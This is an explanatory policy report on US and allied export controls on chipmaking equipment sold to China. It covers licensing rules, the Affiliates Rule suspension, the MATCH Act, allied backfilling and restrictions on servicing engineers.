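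CSIS points out that this reasoning could in principle cover every chipmaking tool in the world, even one a Chinese company builds with Chinese chips. The rule targets American companies and those in allied countries, which would face serious penalties for breaking it. Washington does not expect Chinese companies inside China to comply.

The table shows how the result changes with the details of the order.

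| Order for a plant in China | U.S. licence needed? | Rule that decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Machine useful only for advanced chips, any buyer | Yes | Country-wide control |
| 3B993 machine from California, unlisted plant known to make only 28 nm chips | No | None |
| Same machine, exporter cannot tell what the unlisted plant makes | Yes | End-use control |
| Same machine, unlisted plant known to make 7 nm chips | Yes | End-use control |
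| Same machine, 28 nm plant of a listed company | Yes | Entity List |
| 3B993 machine from South Korea, company with footnote 5 | Yes | Footnote 5 rule |
| Same South Korean machine, listed company without footnote 5 | Usually only if controlled U.S. content exceeds 25% | Ordinary jurisdiction rule |

### What the exporter has to know

The regulations define "knowledge" to include "reason to know", so an exporter cannot escape the end-use control by ignoring obvious signs. BIS publishes a list of these signs, called red flags. An exporter that sees one has to investigate and find a satisfactory explanation before shipping.

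BIS added eight red flags in December 2024, and several describe ways a plant might hide its purpose. One is an order for a machine designed for advanced chips from a plant that supposedly makes older ones. Another is an order from a distributor with no factory for a type of machine that the supplier would normally customise or install for the user. BIS also warns exporters about new customers that share managers or lead engineers with a listed company, or that want a machine designed for a company that has since been listed. A request to service a machine is suspicious if someone has upgraded the machine since it was exported.

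BIS treats each building as a separate facility, but a company could pass wafers through a corridor between an "older" building and an advanced one. A physical connection that would allow this is one of the red flags. The exporter must then treat both buildings as advanced unless it can show otherwise, and BIS tells it to ask for an advisory opinion.

The red flags make it harder for exporters to claim ignorance, but they still get much of their information from the buyer, and they lose the sale if they find a prohibited use. BIS has only a few hundred people overseeing trillions of dollars of exports, so it has to rely on companies to police themselves. CSIS calls the 2022 end-use controls the strictest in the original package, but industry sources told its researchers that Chinese chipmakers had used shell companies and partner firms to deceive exporters and keep buying American equipment.

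BIS can remove doubt by telling a company directly that it needs a licence for a particular customer. It may do this orally and follow up in writing within two working days. BIS used such letters to notify companies about Hua Hong. Not receiving a letter does not excuse an exporter that had reason to know.

### How licensing policy can undo a listing

When BIS listed SMIC in December 2020, it said it would presume denial only for equipment "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm and below, and would judge everything else case by case. Most of the machines in a 7 nm plant can also be used at older nodes, so the presumption of denial covered only a small part of what SMIC needed.

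The House Select Committee on the CCP obtained licence records from two toolmakers. Between January 2021 and December 2024, one filed 196 applications to supply SMIC or its restricted affiliates. BIS approved 110, denied 22 and returned 32 without a decision, and 32 were still pending. The other toolmaker filed 66 applications between January 2021 and September 2024. BIS approved 39, denied 5 and returned 13, and 9 were still pending.

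The approval rates are similar, at 56% and 59%. Among the applications that BIS either approved or denied, the rates rise to 83% and 89%. BIS could also hold up a sale without refusing it by leaving the application undecided, and 41 applications were pending.

These numbers show that SMIC could still receive a large and regular supply of American equipment while on the Entity List. They do not show that BIS approved equipment for SMIC's most advanced lines. The records leave out which machines the licences covered, and the committee thinks they were very likely not advanced ones. The numbers also do not show the value of the sales, since a single application can cover many items or several SMIC affiliates.

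Under the end-use control, BIS generally reviews licence applications for Chinese plants with a presumption of denial. It decides case by case when a foreign supplier sells an equivalent item that needs no U.S. licence. This protects American companies from losing sales for no benefit, but a gap in another country's controls can then weaken the American ones.

In December 2024, BIS tried leniency with closer supervision for XMC, a memory maker that belongs to YMTC. It put XMC on the Entity List but created a licence exception that lets suppliers send it less sensitive tools, as long as its plant is not making advanced-node chips. The exception does not cover machines in classes 3B993 and 3B994. Suppliers must notify BIS 45 days before shipping, report each installation within 30 days, and confirm every year that the equipment is not making advanced chips. CSIS criticizes the exception because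 XMC is reportedly Huawei's main partner for making HBM, so even ordinary tools could help XMC gain the experience it needs.

### The 50% Affiliates Rule

For most of its history, the Entity List did not cover a listed company's legally separate, unlisted subsidiaries. A listed chipmaker could therefore set up a new company to buy what it could not buy itself. BIS tried to close this loophole in September 2025 with the Affiliates Rule, which automatically extends a listing to any foreign company in which listed parties own 50% or more. National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* explains that stakes held by different listed parties are added together, and that the rule applies at each level of a chain of subsidiaries.

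Take an imaginary chipmaker called Alpha, which is on the Entity List:

- Alpha owns half of a plant. The rule covers the plant.
- Alpha owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 50% of a plant. The rule covers both, although Alpha's own share of the plant works out at only 30%.
- Alpha owns 30% of a plant and another listed company owns 20%. The rule covers the plant.
- Alpha owns 49% of a plant, an unlisted investor owns the rest, and Alpha appoints the whole board. The rule does not cover the plant, because it depends on ownership and not control.
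- A city investment fund that is not listed owns Alpha and two other plants. The rule covers neither of the other plants.

The last case resembles one in Shenzhen. BIS listed PXW, one of Huawei's main fabs, in December 2022. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that the city-owned investment company behind PXW also owned SwaySure and PST, which BIS did not list until December 2024. Both were among the top 30 Chinese customers of all five toolmakers between 2022 and 2024. If the Affiliates Rule had existed in 2022, it would have covered them only if BIS had also listed the investment company.

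CXMT has a similar structure. Its sister company, CXJD, buys from all five toolmakers and could keep doing so if BIS listed only CXMT.

BIS could deal with such groups by listing the parent. But Chinese city funds own many businesses, and listing a fund would apply the rule to every business in which it held at least half. State-owned companies accounted for 69% of the five toolmakers' Chinese revenue in 2024, so routinely listing state owners would come close to a country-wide control.

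The rule also requires more of exporters than the end-use control does. Mondaq's *Ignorance Is Not Bliss* (2026) explains that liability is strict, so a company can break the rule without knowing who owns its customer, though BIS may reduce the penalty. If an exporter knows that a listed party owns part of a customer but cannot find out how much, it has to keep investigating or apply for a licence. When several listed parties own a customer, the exporter must follow the strictest terms that apply to any of them, even if that owner has the smallest stake. According to Dechert's *BIS Affiliates Rule* (2026), a law firm briefing, a footnote 5 designation passes to affiliates too, so the rule can also cover foreign-made machines.

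The Affiliates Rule was in force for only about six weeks. The United States suspended it in exchange for China suspending its restrictions on exports of rare earth minerals, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026). BIS suspended the rule for one year from 10 November 2025. In September 2026 the two governments extended their truce, and on 9 November BIS extended the suspension through 10 January 2027, as Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) reports.

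The old position has continued to apply since November 2026. Being owned by a listed company does not by itself bring a separate subsidiary under the listing, although the end-use control may apply and BIS can still list the subsidiary by name. The Affiliates Rule has not been repealed or changed, and it will return automatically if BIS does nothing. National Law Review gives the return date as 10 January 2027, but if the suspension lasts through that day, the rule would return on 11 January.

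Lawyers disagree about what exporters have to do while the rule is suspended. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) advises that the duty to investigate partial ownership continues, but Dechert describes the rule's related provisions as suspended along with its licence requirements. An exporter would be wise to investigate anyway, because a listed company's stake in a customer can be a sign that the machine is going to an advanced plant.

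### Foreign-owned plants in China

The end-use control applies to any plant in China that makes advanced-node chips, even one owned by Samsung, SK Hynix or TSMC. The United States long avoided disrupting these foreign-owned plants by giving them standing approval, under the Validated End-User programme, to bring in American tools without asking each time.

That approval ended for all three companies at the end of 2025, including for TSMC's Nanjing plant, and Washington moved to annual licences. Techzine's *U.S. grants Samsung and SK Hynix temporary leeway in China* reports that the two South Korean companies received permission to keep shipping tools to their Chinese plants during 2026. Annual licences let BIS change its mind without revoking anything, but they make it hard to plan a plant that will run for decades.

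Section 744.23, in its February 2025 version, presumes approval for companies headquartered in the United States or a group of partner countries, unless Chinese owners hold a majority. Approval has become less certain in practice. Wang (2026) reports in *US chip curbs on China complicate SK Hynix's US$45 billion NAND plan* that in November 2026 the US government was withholding permission for American tools that SK Hynix needed at its flash memory plant in Dalian. According to TechSpot's *US export restrictions on China threaten SK Hynix's plans* (2026), the delay put pressure on the company's plans to build in New York, where its subsidiary Solidigm intends to spend about $45 billion on two plants.

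Both South Korean companies have responded to the uncertainty by investing more in China. Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades*, found that they were increasing equipment spending at their Chinese flash memory plants through 2027 to upgrade existing lines. Strong demand for memory is probably one reason, but a company that may lose its licence next year also has a reason to buy equipment now, much as Chinese chipmakers did between rounds of U.S. rules.

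### How the forms compare

In principle, the end-use control is the most precise, because it can allow a machine into a building that makes 28 nm chips and keep it out of a nearby building that makes 7 nm chips. The Entity List is less precise, since it covers a listed company's older plants as well as its advanced ones and misses a new company that does the same work. A country-wide control is precise only for machines used solely in advanced production.

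That order is almost reversed for evasion. A buyer may only need to lie convincingly about what its plant makes to evade an end-use control. Evading a listing takes a new, unlisted company. To evade a country-wide control, someone has to smuggle a large machine into China, and the machine may then need parts and service from a supplier who knows where it should be.

Lam's sales suggest that unlisted buyers can quickly replace listed ones. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that companies already on a U.S. restriction list provided 29% of Lam's Chinese revenue in 2023 but only 7% in 2024. The share from all companies restricted by February 2025 rose from 39% to 59%. The share from customers that were restricted only later therefore grew from about 10% to 52%. The committee does not accuse Lam of breaking any law.

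Some of this growth may reflect how BIS chooses its targets. A company fitting out a large new plant buys many tools and attracts attention, so it is likely to be listed soon afterwards, even if it is not replacing another buyer. But listings do seem to reduce sales to the companies they name. By the committee's figures, the three American toolmakers' combined sales to customers that were already restricted fell by 56% between 2022 and 2024.

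In public comments on the earlier rules, exporters urged BIS to name the advanced-node plants so that they would not have to identify them themselves. CSIS notes that most of the companies listed in December 2024 should already have been covered by the end-use control, and that listing them removed any doubt. Listing them also helped allied governments, which have fewer staff to investigate buyers. However, a seller may take a plant's absence from the list as permission to supply it.

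BIS can legally issue any of these kinds of rule quickly. Kelley Drye's *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) notes that the export control statute exempts BIS from the usual requirements to seek public comment and delay a rule's start. A letter to a supplier can take effect the same day. But BIS still has to gather evidence and get other agencies and governments to agree, which is why PXW's sister plants stayed off the list for two years. The country-wide control already applies to any new plant, so it doesn't require such an investigation.

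The Affiliates Rule places the widest burden on trade because it applies to exporters in every industry, not just toolmakers. This breadth also made it valuable in negotiations, and the United States gave the rule up, at least for a time, in return for rare earths. For node-agnostic machines, BIS could require a licence for every plant in China and approve those that prove they make older chips. This would avoid the damage that a country-wide ban would do to 28 nm production. Buyers would have to provide the proof before the machine shipped, so BIS would not have to identify unacceptable plants itself.

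That option is the best available for dual-use machines, but it would need far more staff. BIS expected the XMC exception, which covered only that company, to produce 306 advance notifications a year. Thirty plants ordering at the same rate would produce more than 9,000 a year. If BIS could not check them properly, it would have to either accept long delays or approve most applications on the buyer's word.

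## Bringing allied suppliers into line

A licence requirement for American companies achieves little if the buyer can get an equivalent machine from Japan. Suppose BIS lists a Chinese plant that was about to buy etching machines from Lam. The plant buys from Tokyo Electron instead and loses some time while its engineers adapt their process to the new machines. Lam loses the order, and Tokyo Electron gains money for research and a customer who may buy again. People who work on export controls call this switch to a foreign supplier backfilling.

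How well American export controls work without allied support depends on the tool. The American company KLA has few foreign rivals in inspection tools, so the United States can do a lot there alone. In dry etching, Japan's Tokyo Electron could take many of the orders that American companies would lose. No American company can supply lithography machines, so restricting them requires either cooperation from the Dutch and Japanese governments or some leverage over the companies that make them.

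### Sales to restricted companies

In 2024 the three American toolmakers together sold $786 million of equipment to Chinese companies already on a U.S. restriction list, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. Tokyo Electron sold them $1.23 billion worth and ASML $2.98 billion. The American total had fallen by 56% since 2022, while the combined total for ASML and Tokyo Electron had more than tripled.

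The committee asked the five toolmakers for sales data covering their fiscal years 2022 to 2024 and part of 2025. All five cooperated, and each had a chance to respond to the findings before publication. The committee counted a customer as restricted if it, or a known parent or subsidiary, was on any of three lists: the Entity List, a Treasury list that limits American investment, and a Pentagon list of companies with ties to the Chinese military. Of these, only the Entity List imposes a licence requirement on tool sales.

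The committee assumed that the companies' figures were accurate. It did not investigate whether any sale broke American, Dutch or Japanese rules, and it does not accuse any toolmaker of breaking them. The totals don't show which machines the customers bought or whether they used them on advanced production lines.

Backfilling can account for less than half of the increase in ASML's and Tokyo Electron's sales to restricted companies. Those sales rose by at least $2.8 billion between 2022 and 2024, while American sales fell by about $1 billion. ASML mainly sells lithography machines, which Lam and Applied Materials don't make, so few of its sales can have replaced American ones. Tokyo Electron competes directly with both American companies, so most of the backfilling must be in its $1.23 billion increase.

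The lists of restricted companies also grew, which inflates the growth in allied sales to them. A machine sold to YMTC in 2024 counts as a sale to a restricted company, but one sold in early 2022, before YMTC was listed, does not. The longer lists should have inflated the American figures too, yet those fell by more than half. This is good evidence that the listings held back American companies far more than their allied competitors.

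Sales by ASML and Tokyo Electron to restricted companies appeared to fall in early 2025, though they stayed above the 2022 level. The committee could not tell whether the two companies had changed their policy or only delayed some shipments.

### What the Netherlands and Japan control

The Netherlands and Japan run their own licensing systems. The Dutch controls cover EUV machines and, since late 2023, ASML's three best immersion models, the NXT:2000i, NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i. Japan introduced country-wide controls on advanced tools the same year. McGuire considers the allies' country-wide controls aligned with the American ones, including in not banning the older immersion machines from the whole of China.

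The larger differences are in how each side treats advanced plants and Chinese toolmakers. The table follows McGuire's account from November 2025.

| What the control covers | United States | Netherlands and Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Tools used only for advanced chips, anywhere in China | Blocked | Largely the same |
| Other tools for an advanced Chinese plant | All American tools blocked | Only certain advanced tools blocked |
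| Servicing at an advanced Chinese plant | Americans need a licence | Largely unrestricted |
| Parts for Chinese toolmakers | Blocked for most major toolmakers, through the Entity List | Blocked only if specially designed for a tool under country-wide control |

McGuire says SMIC South, which runs China's largest 7 nm production line, has lost all access to American technology but still receives allied tools and maintenance, which have helped it expand and improve its yield. The difference between American and allied controls on parts matters for Shanghai Aishengna, whose immersion machines depend on Japanese components.

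The United States has been less strict in practice than the table suggests, and BIS has granted many licences for SMIC. A Dutch or Japanese official could fairly ask whether Washington wants its allies to match its written rules or its actual licensing.

### The exemption for 33 countries

The United States can already control machines made in allied countries through the foreign direct product rule. When BIS extended the rule in December 2024, it exempted 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands. Those two had issued their own country-wide controls after American diplomacy.

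The exemption depends on the country a machine is shipped from, not the toolmaker's nationality. A Dutch or Japanese company that ships a covered machine from a subsidiary in Malaysia, South Korea or Israel is subject to the American rule. It can ship the same machine from its home country without an American licence, unless the machine falls under U.S. jurisdiction for another reason, such as its share of American parts.

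Some of ASML's business falls under U.S. jurisdiction. In 2023 and 2024 the company applied for American licences to send items to SwaySure, SiEn and its own repair subsidiaries in China. BIS had approved none of the applications in the committee's records at the time of the committee's review. But ASML could still supply those customers from the Netherlands, since most of its exports from there need no American licence.

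Japan and the Netherlands kept the exemption without matching American rules on advanced plants, servicing or parts. McGuire would suspend it until they adopt matching rules. BIS could do this by regulation, so the obstacle is mainly diplomatic.

### Negotiation, legal reach and deadlines

Negotiation produced the main Dutch and Japanese controls. IO+ reports that in 2019 the Dutch government, under heavy American pressure, blocked ASML's first EUV sale to China at the last minute. That case was unusually easy because it involved only one company and one type of machine. The broader controls of 2023 took longer. About a year passed between the American rules of October 2022 and the Dutch limits on the three immersion models, and Chinese fabs could keep buying those machines in the meantime.

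A negotiated control gives the ally's own officials a reason to enforce it. They can inspect the toolmaker's records and question its staff, which BIS cannot easily do abroad. The House Select Committee on the CCP suggests offering lower tariffs and joint investment to win such agreements, and writing limits on tool sales into trade deals with Japan and the European Union.

Extending American jurisdiction is faster and does not need an ally's consent. It works because foreign toolmakers depend on American parts. McGuire says that the advanced tools of both ASML and Tokyo Electron contain parts that only American firms make. BIS could forbid an American supplier to sell such a part for any machine bound for China, which would mean regulating a company in its own country. But this works only while foreign toolmakers need American parts, and each use gives them another reason to find suppliers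 elsewhere.

A deadline combines the two approaches. Diplomats negotiate first, and the American rule takes effect if they fail. Sponsors of the MATCH Act present its deadline this way, and *Goodlander Helps Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from Rep. Goodlander's office, lists it as leverage for the talks. The threat gives allies a reason to act soon, but it may make an agreement harder for their governments to defend to voters, who can see that it was made under pressure.

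Allies also have to trust that Washington will keep its own controls in place. It has already suspended the Affiliates Rule as part of a deal with China. A Dutch government that gave up Chinese sales to match an American control would be in a difficult position if a later president traded that control away. A control that Congress has written into law is harder to bargain away than a BIS regulation, which is one argument for the MATCH Act.

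### How the MATCH Act would work

Members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in the House and the Senate in April 2026. The original House text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), sets out this schedule:

- On enactment, BIS and the State Department begin talks with every allied country that makes the covered tools.
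- By day 60, they send Congress a list of the tools and plants that the law covers.
- By day 90, they tell Congress which allies have not yet acted.
- By day 150, they either certify that all the allies have matched the controls or name those that have not.
- They may extend this deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally is taking verifiable steps and the secretaries of defence and energy agree.
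- If any ally still falls short, BIS extends American jurisdiction to covered tools and parts from that country.
- The law expires after five years.

Some news reports give allies five months and others eight because the deadline might be extended. If the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026, the original deadline would be 30 May 2027 and the extended one 28 August 2027.

Chinese fabs could use that time to stock up. At the rate estimated for 2025, they would buy about 37 NXT:1980i machines in 150 days and 59 in 240. The actual numbers would probably be lower, because ASML's sales to China have since slowed. The original text requires officials to take steps against stockpiling only if they ask for the extension, so it requires no such steps during the first 150 days.

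#### Which tools and plants it covers

The bill covers tools and parts that no Chinese company makes in high volume at a quality comparable to the market leader's. It names some of these, including all immersion lithography machines, cryogenic etching tools, tools that deposit cobalt, and equipment for making through-silicon vias (the vertical connections in stacked memory such as HBM). It also covers the node-agnostic tools in class 3B993 unless officials decide otherwise. The controls would apply throughout China, except at existing plants that remain foreign-owned, such as Samsung's.

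The bill goes further for a second group of plants, blocking almost everything under American jurisdiction. Senate Democrats say this group includes all facilities run by CXMT, Hua Hong, Huawei, SMIC and YMTC. The House text adds any plant that makes chips at the direction of one of these companies, which would cover a nominally independent fab working for Huawei.

The same text covers plants that share an owner with any Chinese toolmaker. It would have covered PXW, SwaySure and PST, because their city-owned parent also owns the toolmaker SiCarrier. But Chinese government bodies own many fabs and toolmakers, so "common ownership", read literally, could extend to much of the country's state-owned chip industry, including plants that have nothing to do with AI.

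#### Changes to the bill and its status

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the MATCH Act by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April 2026 (The Lobby News, *MATCH Act*). In June, the lead sponsor, Michael Baumgartner, submitted a further revision to the House (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It asks allies to adopt a presumption of denial for exports to key plants. For servicing, it asks them only to require a licence, whereas the original bill called for a policy of refusing those licences.

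The bill then stalled until November, when a scandal at the AI chip designer Nvidia renewed interest in export controls. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that lawmakers circulated new versions of several chip bills to attach to the annual defence bill. House Speaker Mike Johnson and House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries both supported adding chip restrictions.

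As of 4 December 2026, the MATCH Act was close to passing but not yet law. Eastland reports that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had approved its inclusion in the defence bill the day before, and that his was the last approval it needed. Congressional leaders had not released the bill's final text, and neither chamber had voted on it. Eastland's sources said toolmakers would need American permission to service restricted machines but would not face an outright ban.

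Congress has passed the defence bill every year for half a century. The House approved its own version in July by only 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*), so the final vote could still be tight. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace that President Trump would have to sign the bill because he wants the military spending (*The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026). If the MATCH Act were dropped from the bill, it would have a good chance of returning in 2027, since its co-sponsor Chuck Schumer leads the party that will then control the Senate.

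### Objections from allies and China

The Dutch government objects to the bill on principle as much as for its cost. It called the bill's reach over ASML's sales unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said "The US is not the boss of Veldhoven", referring to the town where ASML has its headquarters. The Hindustan Times reports that the European Commission also wants Congress to drop the bill. The Netherlands would rather decide licences case by case and cooperate voluntarily with other governments.

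The sponsors can reply that an ally avoids American jurisdiction by adopting the controls itself, but this answers only part of the objection. Under the original text, allies are to refuse licences for the covered tools, or do something with the same practical effect, so a Dutch minister would sign the refusals without being able to decide the cases. Even after an ally complied, officials would be allowed, but not obliged, to lift the American controls. A promise to lift them automatically would make compliance more attractive.

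John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP and co-sponsored the bill, argues that the two countries share a security interest. He also told a Dutch newspaper that China will use ASML's machines to build its own industry and eventually push ASML out of the market. ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, thinks a ban would only speed this up.

Estimates of ASML's losses vary because they rest on different assumptions. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) attributes 33% of the company's 2025 revenue to China, but that figure is China's share of machine sales. *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) puts China's share of total net sales at 29.1%, and ASML expects about 20% for 2026.

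Dassen warned that a full servicing ban could reduce ASML's revenue by 14–15% and its operating income by 16–17%. Based on 2025 revenue of €32.7 billion, the lost revenue would exceed €4.5 billion. His figure probably includes lost machine sales, because ASML's servicing revenue in China is usually estimated at only $1–1.5 billion a year. The losses should be smaller if BIS grants some servicing licences.

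The level playing field that the sponsors promise would help some companies more than others. Lam and Applied Materials would benefit if Tokyo Electron lost the same Chinese customers. ASML has no American rival in lithography, so it would give up sales without gaining protection from a competitor.

Dutch critics also accuse Washington of protecting its own companies, because the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China in return for a share of the proceeds. That complaint is somewhat weaker now that Nvidia says it has stopped shipping the H200, the best chip it could sell to China under licence, and the same defence package includes a ban on selling newer ones. But according to Eastland, the ban applies to chips a generation more advanced than the H200, so the administration could still approve H200 sales while sales of Dutch machines remained blocked.

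The sponsors can do less about Chinese retaliation than about any other objection. IO+ says that China is expected to further limit exports of critical raw materials, to Europe as well as the United States. The threat is credible because China won the suspension of the Affiliates Rule by restricting rare earths. The House Select Committee on the CCP argues instead that this leverage is a reason to act sooner, because toolmakers become easier to threaten as their Chinese revenue grows. That may be true in the long run, but acting sooner would not help a European manufacturer that ran short of rare earths next year.

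In 2026 China also issued decrees under which it can severely punish a foreign firm for abandoning a contract because another government's sanctions require it. If the United States ordered ASML to stop serving a customer in China, the company could face punishment in China for complying or in the United States for refusing. A Dutch ban might not solve this problem, because Dutch law is also foreign to China.

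The conflict would be worst for existing maintenance contracts, because a toolmaker can decline a new order without breaking a contract but can less easily end a service agreement it has already signed. BIS could reduce the conflict by licensing work under old contracts for a limited time, although this would let the plants keep their machines running longer.

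## Restricting engineers, servicing and process knowledge

A plant can own every machine it needs and still make bad chips. Its engineers have to set up each machine, make several hundred steps work together and work out why results drift. Much of this know-how comes from the toolmakers, whose staff work inside their customers' plants. A government can restrict know-how as well as machines, but know-how is harder to stop at a border because engineers can email it or carry it in their heads.

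### What is written down and what is not

The recipe, a list of settings for one step on one machine, is the easiest part of process knowledge to copy. For an etching tool, it gives the gases, pressure, power, temperature and time. A thief can put hundreds of recipes on a memory stick, but they will seldom work unchanged in another plant, because no two machines behave identically and each step depends on how the previous one left the wafer. Engineers have to run test wafers, measure them and adjust the settings, often for months.

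This tuning matters because losses compound from step to step. If a process has 500 steps and each ruins 0.2% of the chips, the yield is 37%. If engineers halve the loss at every step, the yield rises to 61%. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why a plant with the right machines can spend years catching up.

| Kind of knowledge | What files and documents contain | What depends on people |
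|---|---|---|
| Recipes | Nearly all the settings | Why engineers chose them |
| Tuning for yield | Test results and past changes | Judging which change to try next |
| Fault-finding | Manuals and error logs | Recognising faults that no manual describes |
| Tool software | The program and its updates | Correcting it, which usually takes the maker's programmers |
| Calibration | Reference values for each machine | Making the adjustment and checking it |

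*ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) describes how much ASML's machines depend on the people who service them. ASML keeps about 10,000 support engineers in its customers' plants, working twelve-hour shifts day and night. Each trains for nearly a year before working on a machine unsupervised. One engineer felt a barely perceptible distortion in a cooling hose and caught the fault before the hose burst and stopped the machine.

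Nobody at ASML knows how to build or run an entire EUV machine. The knowledge is spread among thousands of people at ASML and its suppliers. A rival that hires a few of them therefore gets help with some parts of the machine, but little help fitting those parts together.

### The U.S. persons rule

Most export controls apply to items. Suppose an American engineer flies to China to repair a Japanese etching machine, using Japanese parts and a Japanese manual. No American product is involved, so the item controls may not apply. In October 2022 BIS closed this gap by regulating the work of American engineers themselves.

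The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) relies on BIS's existing legal power to stop Americans from supporting foreign programmes for weapons of mass destruction. BIS argued that advanced chips could contribute to such programmes, so it notified all "U.S. persons" that they needed a licence to help make those chips in China. The term includes American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, anyone in the United States, and American companies.

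BIS expected the main part of this rule to produce only five licence applications a year, out of 1,700 for the whole October 2022 package. Since applications also faced a presumption of denial, BIS probably expected most people to stop the work instead of applying.

The current rule, *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, is in eCFR, the online edition of U.S. federal regulations. It covers items outside ordinary U.S. jurisdiction and applies the end-use control's test, which depends on what a person knows about the plant, to both supply and servicing. A U.S. person therefore needs a licence to supply or service a chipmaking tool at a Chinese-owned plant unless they know that the plant makes only older chips. The rule is stricter about supplying machines on the country-wide list, which requires a licence anywhere in China. Servicing those machines requires a licence only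 at an advanced-node plant.

The rule applies to people who authorise a shipment, deliver it or service the equipment. It doesn't cover clerical staff who only arrange transport or prepare documents, or plants in China whose ultimate owners are based in countries such as South Korea. BIS reviews applications case by case if an unrestricted item could do the same job, and it takes existing contracts into account.

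The rule also has a large exclusion for individuals. The Bureau of Industry and Security says its 2023 revisions added exclusions, and the text now exempts Americans who work for companies based in the United States or in a group of partner countries. An American employed by ASML can therefore repair a Dutch machine at SMIC's most advanced plant, provided the machine and its parts are outside U.S. jurisdiction. Lam can't do the same with a machine it built in Malaysia, because the exclusion doesn't cover American companies themselves. An American who works or freelances for SMIC also still needs a licence.

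The rule therefore does little to stop companies from allied countries from providing servicing. It mainly restricts American companies and Americans who work for Chinese ones. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments to BIS on October 2022 IFR* (2023) described the package, including its limits on U.S. persons, as novel, complex and unilateral. The last criticism has held up best, since Japan and the Netherlands have never adopted equivalent limits.

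### The withdrawal of October 2022

Within days, Applied Materials, KLA and Lam had begun pulling employees out of YMTC or were preparing to do so, Bloomberg reported in *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China’s Yangtze Memory After Biden Ban*. Dozens of employees of American toolmakers had been stationed there, according to The Asia Business Daily's *US Semiconductor Equipment Companies Begin Halting Support for Chinese Factories*. The companies also stopped supporting YMTC's existing machines and suspended the installation of new ones.

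ASML is Dutch, but it had to act because of its American employees. eeNews Europe's *Chip war turns to personnel* quotes a memo in which managers told U.S. employees, including foreign nationals living in the United States, not to directly or indirectly service, ship to or support any customer in China until further notice. The instruction was much broader than the rule, which was aimed at advanced plants, because ASML had not yet worked out which plants the rule affected.

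Applied Materials expected the new regulations to reduce its sales by about $400 million in one quarter, plus or minus $150 million, according to S&P Global. That estimate covers all the new rules, including those that reduced machine sales, and not just the personnel rule.

### How long the tools kept running

The best evidence for withdrawing engineers predates the 2022 rule. Fujian Jinhua had just built a $6 billion plant and was still bringing machines into operation when BIS listed it in 2018. *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China* (Khan, 2020) reports that staff from Applied Materials left the same day, and that engineers from KLA, Lam and ASML soon followed. Jinhua halted operations in 2019.

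ASML had no clear legal duty to leave Jinhua. Khan suggests it may have left because its lithography machines were of little use without American etching, deposition and inspection tools. Japanese executives said they would not sell to listed Chinese companies, partly to avoid a backlash from Washington. Jinhua therefore lost nearly all foreign help at once, before its process worked. It also lost access to American machines and materials, so its failure cannot be attributed to the engineers' departure alone.

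McGuire says the restrictions caused all American companies to stop on-site and remote support at advanced Chinese plants. Three years later, however, SMIC South was still expanding with allied help, which suggests that withdrawing American servicing alone was not enough.

This evidence covers the plant as a whole, so it doesn't show how often SMIC's American tools broke down, who repaired them or how many SMIC replaced with Japanese and Chinese ones. It also doesn't show what would happen to DUV machines without ASML, since ASML's engineers never left. But it rules out a quick collapse at an established plant that keeps its allied suppliers. Jinhua shows that a new plant is far more vulnerable, so an early withdrawal probably achieves much more than a late one.

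### Would a full servicing ban stop the DUV machines?

The United States has tried for years to persuade its allies to stop servicing advanced Chinese plants. In March 2024 Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, said that Washington was pressing allied governments to end repairs even under contracts signed before the controls (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). According to McGuire, these efforts had achieved little by late 2025.

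ASML is allowed to do basic maintenance on its machines in China but not to upgrade them in ways that substantially improve their performance, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines*. The distinction between maintenance and upgrades is hard to enforce. For example, a new wafer stage (the platform that moves the wafer under the lens) might only restore a worn machine to its original accuracy, or it might make the machine more accurate than it was when new.

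McGuire proposes a way to ban servicing by companies in allied countries without waiting for their governments to act. General Prohibition 10, a provision of U.S. export law, bars dealings in items obtained or used in breach of the rules. He wants BIS to declare that the advanced plants marked with footnote 5 on the Entity List have probably acquired tools illegally or will use them to make chips illegally. Any company in the world would then need a licence to service machines at those plants. The MATCH Act would instead restrict servicing by statute.

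His approach would be quick, but the presumption seems open to challenge. BIS approved well over a hundred licence applications to supply SMIC and its restricted affiliates, and ASML sold its machines under Dutch licences or when no licence was required. BIS would have to explain why it assumes a violation even at plants that had permission to buy.

#### The case that machines would degrade

Advocates expect a servicing ban to work because chipmaking tools degrade with use. Lenses, lasers and wafer stages lose performance, and the machine's software and calibration have to be adjusted to compensate. A scanner may still run after its maker leaves, but it stops more often and aligns each layer less accurately. The loss of accuracy hurts a 7 nm plant more than a 28 nm one, because the multiple patterning used at 7 nm leaves little room for misalignment.

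A hypothetical plant shows how moderate losses add up. Suppose its scanners are available 90% of the time and its yield is 40%. Without ASML, availability falls to 75% and yield to 35%. Output then falls to:

(75 / 90) × (35 / 40) ≈ 73% of its former level

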